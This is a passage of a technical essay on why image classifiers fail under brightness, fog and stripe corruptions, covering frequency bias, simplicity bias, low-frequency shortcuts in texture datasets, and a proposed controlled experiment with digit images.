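The division also increases sensitivity to faint noise. On an empty background with noise responses of about 0.05, r is also 0.05 and the output is 0.33. Division therefore raises the noise from 2% to 12% of the edge's strength. A front end like this would tend to reverse the trade-off of noise training, doing better on broad changes and worse on grain. Yin and colleagues' high-pass filter, which also blocks uniform steps, had that effect on ImageNet but didn't help with any corruption on CIFAR-10.

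Neither operation fully corrects for the stripe. Inversion changes only the sign of the filter's response, so taking the absolute value would make reversed strokes look like ordinary ones, but the stripe's two edges would remain.

### Drift towards a constant prediction

The published errors of several digit networks under brightness corruption match those of a classifier that gives every image the same label. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) describes a general tendency that could cause this. As inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often approach the "optimal constant solution", the best prediction it could make without using the input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this solution gives each label a probability equal to its frequency in the training set.

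Kang and colleagues found the trend across eight datasets, including CIFAR-10-C, and in both convolutional networks and transformers. To explain it, they measured how strongly the features at each layer drive the next one. In the later layers of networks that classify digits, this signal weakened as the digits were rotated further, because the features of unfamiliar inputs lay increasingly outside the directions to which the weights respond. The output then depended mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When they set the features near the end of the network to zero and passed on only the biases, the prediction was close to the label frequencies. The signal weakened similarly in networks with batch normalization, layer normalization or neither.

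This fits the 88.7% error surprisingly well. Ones are the most common digit in MNIST, and answering "1" every time gives that error. But the label frequencies favour "1" only slightly. Ones make up 11.4% of the test set and twos 10.3%, which corresponds to a difference of only 0.1 between the network's scores for the two labels. Any leftover signal larger than that could change every answer to another digit, as may have happened in the nuisance-extended network.

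It is uncertain whether brightening digits weakens the signal. Kang and colleagues' digit experiments used rotation and adversarial changes, not brightness. The adversarial changes were an exception because they strengthened the features and moved the predictions away from the constant. Impulse noise had the same effect in a network trained to predict age from photographs of faces. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

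In the first layer, brightening halves the response of an edge detector, which would let the biases dominate, but it pushes the responses of filters with a large weight sum far beyond their usual range. Nado and colleagues observed features outside their training range in corrupted photographs and linked such shifts to confident mistakes.

Large features can also lead a network to give every image the same label. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that, for very wide fully connected networks with rectifiers, the output becomes a linear function of distance along any direction from the origin. If a digit were brightened without limit, the uniform step would eventually outweigh the digit. Every score would then rise or fall in proportion to b, and the network would give every image the label whose score rose fastest. Real brightening stops at white, so a network may never reach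 that regime.

The two mechanisms lead to different levels of confidence. A network whose outputs have drifted to the label frequencies gives its top digit a probability of about 11%, while one whose scores grow with brightness gives it a probability near 100%. The predicted probabilities on brightened digits would therefore distinguish the two mechanisms, even if both networks classify every image as a "1".

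## What the failures suggest about inductive bias

A learner's inductive bias is what makes it prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. One argument traces the failures under fog, brightness and stripe to a bias towards low frequencies:

1. Low frequencies hold most of the energy in an image.
2. Networks trained by gradient descent favour strong, simple features.
3. They therefore rely on low frequencies even where finer detail predicts the label better.
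4. Corruptions that change low frequencies therefore break them.

The argument works fairly well for pictures of textures. It works less well for ordinary photographs, and for handwritten digits a simpler explanation fits the evidence better.

### Energy and information

The claim about energy is true of photographs. Yin and colleagues found this in CIFAR-10, and Chan and colleagues found it in CIFAR-100 and in SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Much of this energy comes from the image's average intensity, which the zero-frequency component represents. If a photograph's pixels have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, that component holds 80% of the energy. For a digit with 100 white pixels on black, it holds 13%.

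Energy measures how strong a pattern is, and even a weak pattern can reveal a lot about the label. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered photographs. The networks reached more than 30% accuracy on pictures reduced to globs of colour, and 50% on fine detail so faint that people could hardly see it. Both results are far above chance, since there are 1,000 classes.

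The useful frequencies also differ between classes. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) compared the average spectra of ten ImageNet classes. Zebra images had unusually strong middle and high frequencies, while hummingbird images had less energy than other classes at almost every frequency. Both were among the first classes a network learned to recognize.

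### Why strong and simple features come first

Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, give a mathematical reason why networks learn strong patterns first. They study deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, so the whole network is equivalent to a single weight matrix. They describe each image by its principal components, perpendicular directions ordered by how much energy the training images have along them.

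Let dᵢ be the energy along direction i, and let mᵢ measure how strongly that direction goes with a given label. With a squared-error loss and a learning rate η, one training step changes the weight wᵢ to

wᵢ − η(dᵢwᵢ − mᵢ)

The weight settles at mᵢ/dᵢ, and each step multiplies its remaining error by 1 − ηdᵢ. If one direction has an energy of 100, another has an energy of 1, and η is 0.005, each step halves the error along the first direction and reduces the error along the second by 0.5%. After ten steps, 0.1% of the initial error remains along the first direction and 95% along the second.

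Hacohen and Weinshall prove that deep linear networks with wide enough hidden layers learn the principal components of their data approximately in order of strength, starting with the strongest. They call this principal-component bias. If the statistics of photographs are roughly the same across the frame, their principal components are close to sine waves, and the strongest have low frequencies. Such networks should therefore learn the low frequencies first, because those carry the most energy.

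The energies dᵢ come from the images alone, so this effect, unlike spectral bias, does not depend on the labels. A network would learn its weight on average brightness early even if brightness were unrelated to the label, although that weight would then be close to zero.

Hacohen and Weinshall found that convolutional networks learn examples in an order similar to that of linear networks. Whitening the data, which rescales every direction to the same variance, weakened this common order but did not remove it.

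The theory predicts the order in which a network learns features, but not which ones it relies on at the end of training. After 1,000 steps in the example, less than 1% of the weak direction's error remains, and both weights are close to the values they would have reached if learned in any other order. Principal-component bias can explain a lasting reliance on low frequencies only if training stops early or if learning one feature prevents the network from learning another.

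Work on simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to use only the simplest sufficient features, suggests that the second condition can hold. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) built images from an MNIST block and a CIFAR block that both indicated the same label. Networks reached 100% accuracy using only the MNIST block, and changing the CIFAR block had no effect, even though a network trained on the CIFAR block alone reached 95.4%. In a synthetic dataset with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, fully connected networks again used only the simple feature.

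*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines simplicity bias as dependence on a low-dimensional projection of the input. It proves that if a straight boundary can separate the classes, a network with one hidden layer depends mainly on the single direction that separates them. The researchers also trained a second network on features the first had not used. The combined networks were significantly more robust to Gaussian noise, which suggests the ignored features were useful. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extends the theory to classes that no straight boundary can separate, and suggests that training to a very small loss may strengthen the bias.

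In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues explain how training could favor simple features. Every example changes a simple feature's weights in the same direction, while different examples change a complex feature's weights in different directions, so the changes partly cancel. The paper also describes two other accounts. In gradient starvation, described by Pezeshki and colleagues (2021), a feature closely tied to the label reduces how much the network learns from other features. Chiang and colleagues (2023) found a preference for simple solutions even with training methods that use no gradients, and they attribute it to the fact that many more weight settings produce simple solutions than complex ones. If they are right, the preference doesn't come specifically from gradient descent.

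### Simple does not mean low-frequency

The definitions of a simple feature in these results don't involve spatial frequency. To test whether networks always learn low frequencies first, Wang and colleagues generated 32×32 pictures in four classes and limited one class to a single band of frequencies. An 18-layer residual network learned that class first whichever band they chose, even the highest. They conclude that networks first learn whichever frequencies best distinguish the classes.

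In the experiment, however, the class that contains only the highest frequencies is also the only class without lower ones, so the network could have recognized it by the missing low frequencies without learning anything about the high ones.

In *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, Lin, Gao and Sang (2022) provide better evidence by changing the spectrum of real photographs. They first tracked how strongly each frequency band affected the loss as a 50-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. Low frequencies affected the loss most at first, but high frequencies overtook them over about 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and remained dominant.

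They then used learned filters to add high-frequency energy while leaving low frequencies unchanged. In one version of the dataset, every class got the same filters. In the other, each class got its own, so the added detail indicated the label. In both versions, the frequencies the model emphasized early in training followed the new spectrum.

The two versions differed in how well the networks could eventually use fine detail. When Lin and colleagues kept only frequencies above a radius of 10 in the test images, accuracy was 79.0% with class-specific filters and 20.4% with shared ones, compared with 43.2% for the original dataset. The strength of a frequency band therefore influenced when the network began to use it, while its relation to the label determined how useful it became. If a preference for low frequencies comes from the spectrum of the training images, it should disappear when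 that spectrum changes.

The amount of training data may matter as well. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, which includes both the rule and the information needed to correct its mistakes. Suppose a broad shading cue takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.2 bits of correction per label, while a rule based on fine detail takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.05. The shading cue gives the shorter description up to 6,000 examples, after which the detailed rule does. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved between features in the order this theory predicts.

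### Low-frequency shortcuts in pictures of textures

Experiments by Şirin and colleagues best support the claim that networks rely on low frequencies even where finer detail predicts better. In the tasks they studied, the label depends on fine, repeated patterns spread over the picture.

| Dataset | Task | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIDER Colorectal | Tissue under a microscope | 77,000 | 14 |
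| TextileNet | Fabrics | 350,000 | 27 |
| GTOS | Ground surfaces | 30,000 | 40 |
| TinyGenImages | Real or AI-generated pictures | 35,000 | 2 |

They compared these with CIFAR-10, where overall shape matters more.

Şirin and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which resembles the Fourier transform but builds a picture from cosine waves alone. It arranges their strengths in a grid, with the constant term in the top left corner and finer waves towards the bottom right. The researchers set one diagonal of the grid after another to zero, starting from the top left, and converted the result back into a picture. They did this to training and test images, and trained a new network for each number of diagonals removed.

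Removing the first eight diagonals discards only 36 of the 50,176 coefficients in each colour channel of a 224×224 image, or 0.07%.

They also measured how much a trained network used each diagonal by removing it from the test images and recording the loss of accuracy. They say a network has a low-frequency shortcut if the largest losses come from low-frequency diagonals and a new network trained without some of these diagonals is more accurate on ordinary test images. The second condition matters because relying on low frequencies is not a fault if they predict the label best.

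All the texture datasets met both conditions. Removing the lowest frequencies raised ordinary accuracy on them by up to 10%, but on CIFAR-10 by only 0.6%, little more than the variation between runs. Deleting information cannot help an ideal learner, so the gains show that the networks had been using the full images poorly.

Removing the constant term alone produces most of the gain in the detailed results. The table shows accuracy averaged over six combinations of training settings.

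| Diagonals removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground surfaces, ResNet-50, SGD optimizer (%) | 69.0 | 76.0 | 75.4 | 76.8 | 75.9 |
| Ground surfaces, ResNet-50, Adam optimizer (%) | 69.7 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 75.3 |
| Tissue, small vision transformer (%) | 78.5 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 82.2 |

Removing the first diagonal gives every picture the same average red, green and blue. On these two datasets, the misleading cue therefore seems to be mainly average colour and brightness, not slow variation across the picture. Subtracting each picture's average colour would have the same effect without a frequency transform.

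The gain of up to 40% in mild fog is weaker evidence about what the networks had learned, because Şirin and colleagues also removed the low frequencies from the foggy test images. Doing so deletes much of the fog and would help even a network that never relied on a shortcut. The best accuracy in fog was still well below ordinary accuracy, which they attribute to the smaller changes that fog makes at high frequencies.

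Pruning, or removing frequencies, can make networks more vulnerable to blur. The original networks lost little accuracy under Gaussian blur because they relied little on the detail it removes, while the networks trained without low frequencies relied on that detail more. Their accuracy on blurred pictures rose when the benefit of better features outweighed this added vulnerability and fell when it didn't.

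Pruning improved ordinary accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of four architectures and three datasets. Both exceptions were vision transformers on TextileNet, a dataset of fabric images. Removing one diagonal ended a 50-layer residual network's heavy reliance on low frequencies, whereas a small transformer came to rely on the lowest frequencies that remained. Şirin and colleagues suggest that transformers have a stronger low-frequency bias, and that TextileNet contains more misleading broad patterns because its pictures show people wearing the fabrics in front of a background.

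Two further datasets show why reliance and shortcuts need separate tests. Networks that classified galaxies or satellite pictures relied heavily on low frequencies. Pruning these frequencies lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1%, so this reliance was not a shortcut by the definition above. It still made the networks vulnerable to corruption, since pruning raised average accuracy on corrupted pictures by 3% to 7%.

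### Pretrained models

Şirin and colleagues repeated the pruning with five large pretrained models. They kept each model's weights fixed and trained only a final linear layer for the new task.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Task | Ordinary accuracy as low frequencies are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86 | Ground surfaces | Rises by up to 1.5% |
| DINOv3 | 840 | Ground surfaces | Stable at first, then falls |
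| CLIP | 151 | Ground surfaces | Falls sharply |
| Hibou-L | 300 | Tissue | Stable at first, then falls |
| CONCH 1.5 | 307 | Tissue | Falls sharply |

DINOv2, DINOv3 and Hibou-L learned from images alone, while CLIP and CONCH learned from images paired with text. Only DINOv2 shows a low-frequency shortcut by the paper's definition, and pruning raised its accuracy on corrupted images by up to 4%. CLIP depended most on low frequencies, and its accuracy fell by 8% to 15% when any one of the first four diagonals was removed from the test images. Şirin and colleagues suggest that this is because training on captions favors broad descriptions of an image, and that training without elaborate augmentation may also contribute.

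These results are not fully comparable with those of the smaller networks. The smaller networks were trained on pruned pictures from the start, whereas only the final layer of the pretrained models was trained on them, so CLIP's fall in accuracy may reflect unfamiliar input as well as the loss of useful information.

Size alone did not guarantee better results. On tissue, a residual network with 25 million parameters scored 84% before pruning and 88% after. CONCH scored 82% without pruning and Hibou-L scored 90%.

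### Texture bias and sensitivity to fine detail

A preference for low frequencies seems to contradict a well-known finding about ImageNet networks. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the surface pattern of a chair. Convolutional networks tended to name the object that supplied the texture, while people tended to go by shape. Texture consists largely of fine detail, so these networks appear to favour high frequencies.

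Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the texture in the combined pictures covered the background as well as the object, giving it more area than the shape. The texture also carried some colour and local shape, and people answered by clicking icons that showed outlines.

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time, instead of making two compete, and measured the share of accuracy that remained. They smoothed away texture with an edge-preserving filter. They disrupted overall shape by cutting the image into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6×6 grid.

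| Share of accuracy kept (%) | Texture suppressed | Overall shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 83 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | – | – | 62 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | – | – | 65 |
| People | – | – | 76 |

(The dashes mark results that Burgert and colleagues give only as a chart.)

They conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. But the 80% figure doesn't rule out substantial reliance on texture. In their checks, a nearly identical filter left about half the high-frequency energy, so the networks may still have had enough texture to use.

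Neither result suggests a general preference for low frequencies. Taken with the work on fabrics and ground surfaces, they suggest that networks used fine patterns or small parts on ImageNet, where overall shape would also have worked, but average colour on pictures of textures, where fine patterns would have worked better. Both cases fit Wang and colleagues' finding that shortcuts could consist of textures, shapes or colours, depending on which made the training task easiest.

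Even on ordinary photographs, relying on low frequencies can be better. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports on two 18-layer residual networks trained on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. One could learn only from the low frequencies and the other only from the high frequencies, because the rest of each picture's spectrum came from randomly chosen other pictures. Both networks reached high training accuracy, but the one that used low frequencies did better on new pictures, so finer detail predicted the label less reliably in this case.

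Yin and colleagues' heat maps showed that ordinary networks are very sensitive to high frequencies. Chan and colleagues found that the gradient of an ordinary network's loss has far more high-frequency content than the network's training photographs.

A network's sensitivity to a pattern can differ from its reliance on it, because sensitivity is the effect of adding a fixed amount of the pattern, while reliance is the effect of removing what the picture already contains. Suppose a network's score is 1 times the strength of a low-frequency pattern plus 5 times the strength of a high-frequency one, and a typical picture has strengths of 10 and 0.5. Removing the low-frequency pattern lowers the score from 12.5 to 2.5, but adding one unit of it raises the score by only 1, compared with 5 for the high-frequency pattern.

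Hacohen and Weinshall's formula explains why such weights are common. The final weight is mᵢ/dᵢ, so if two patterns are equally tied to the label, the weaker one gets the larger weight. A network can therefore learn strong low-frequency patterns first, depend on them for most of its score, and still make the most errors on images with fine noise.

### Filters in front of the network

If models fail under fog and contrast loss because they rely on low frequencies, removing those frequencies should reduce the failures. When Yin and colleagues applied a high-pass filter, accuracy under both corruptions rose on ImageNet but fell on CIFAR-10.

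The filters also changed accuracy on clean images, so the table gives the drop from clean accuracy, in points, for each corruption. The low-pass filters kept frequencies of up to 22 cycles on ImageNet and 7 on CIFAR-10.

| Points of accuracy lost | No filter | High-pass | Low-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, brightness | 6.5 | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| ImageNet, fog | 19.1 | 10.4 | 30.5 |
| ImageNet, contrast | 31.7 | 25.9 | 36.1 |
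| CIFAR-10, brightness | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 6.3 | 5.7 | 10.4 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 14.0 | 15.7 | 23.2 |

Forcing a network to use only low frequencies increases the loss in every row. Removing the very lowest frequencies nearly halves the loss from fog on ImageNet but makes little difference on CIFAR-10. The first result therefore supports the argument on both datasets, but the second supports it mainly on ImageNet.

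Despite its name, the high-pass filter lets most slow variation through, because on both datasets it keeps every frequency component with at least one cycle in each direction. It removes the average intensity and all components that vary only horizontally or only vertically, including very fine ones. The gain on fog therefore came from deleting fewer than 1% of the components of each ImageNet image.

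The filter removes a uniform shift, so it should have helped most with brightness if a shift in average intensity were the main problem. But it reduced the loss by less than a point. The rest probably comes from clipping and from the brightness corruption changing coloured pixels unevenly.

Performance on low-contrast images improved more, although the filter does not restore contrast. Fading a picture leaves its average intensity unchanged but reduces the variation around that average. Once the filter removes the average, the faded picture is a weaker copy of the filtered original, so the network may recognize it more easily.

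Heavy reliance on low frequencies does not always lead to failure, because a feature's strength can make it hard to disturb. Şirin and colleagues report that CIFAR-10 networks get most of their accuracy from the lower half of the spectrum, yet mild fog hardly affects them. They attribute this to reliance that is spread evenly over many low frequencies instead of concentrated in a few. Saikia and colleagues likewise describe ordinary networks as more robust to low-frequency corruptions than to high-frequency ones.

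### Responses that training leaves undetermined

Networks may fail on digits without having any preference for low frequencies. If the training images never vary in intensity, many responses to a change in intensity fit them equally well. Standard architectures don't make a network ignore such changes, so it may learn a response that fails. Yin and colleagues make the general point that models may lack robustness simply because nothing in training favors it.

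This follows exactly from Hacohen and Weinshall's training rule for a linear network, although they don't discuss it. If the training images have no energy along some direction, dᵢ and mᵢ are both zero, so every update is zero and the weight keeps its random initial value. For example, training never changes the weights of a corner pixel that is black in every digit, but those weights affect the output once someone brightens the picture.

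Convolutional networks reuse the same filter at every position, so the digit strokes train all of its weights. Training on clean digits still doesn't determine how the whole network behaves on a grey background. Filters whose weights sum to zero would ignore a uniform shift in brightness, but the training doesn't require such filters.

Several observations about digits support this reading. Networks trained on clean MNIST range from nearly full accuracy to chance on brightened images, but we would expect more uniform failure if the cause were a general preference for low frequencies. Mu and Gilmer's network made almost no errors on brightness, fog or stripe after training on the same corruption. Some digit networks also fail on impulse noise, a high-frequency corruption that changes the black background.

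When the training data don't determine how a network responds to a corruption, chance determines only part of the response. Faller and Martin's five copies of one network differed greatly on the stripe corruption but all did well on brightness, so something about the architecture or its training consistently led to good performance on brightness. This is still an inductive bias, but it concerns how a network extrapolates to new intensities rather than which frequencies it relies on.

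The same explanation does not cover every failure on photographs. Yin and colleagues trained one network with added noise and one without, using the same CIFAR-10 pictures with the same range of exposures, but the noise-trained network did much worse in fog. The gains from pruning on images of tissue and ground surfaces are also hard to explain this way, because they occur on ordinary test images without any new kind of variation. Both results are consistent with a harmful reliance on low frequencies.

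Training on brightened digits can't distinguish between the two readings because it should help under either one. It supplies the missing variation and also makes average intensity useless as a cue. A better experiment would change how the training images' energy is distributed across frequencies while keeping their intensities fixed. Lin and colleagues came close to this, but they measured the order of learning and accuracy on filtered images, not robustness to fog or brightness.

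A controlled experiment could use two training sets of digit images. In the first, the strokes would have an intensity of 0.75 on a grey background of 0.5. In the second, the strokes would alternate between 0.25 and 0.75 from pixel to pixel, like a checkerboard, on the same background. Both sets would have the same shapes and the same energy around mid-grey, but the energy would move from low frequencies in the first set to high frequencies in the second. Researchers could train several copies of one convolutional network on each set, then test them with a uniform shift of 0.25 and with a checkerboard of the same strength, neither of which would cause clipping.

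If networks depend on whichever frequencies are strong in training, the uniform shift should do more damage after training on plain strokes, and the checkerboard should do more after training on checkered ones. If the responses are undetermined, either change could cause failures after either kind of training, with large differences between copies of the network. If the uniform shift did more damage in both cases, the cause would be the convolutional architecture or its training procedure, since the images would no longer favour low frequencies.
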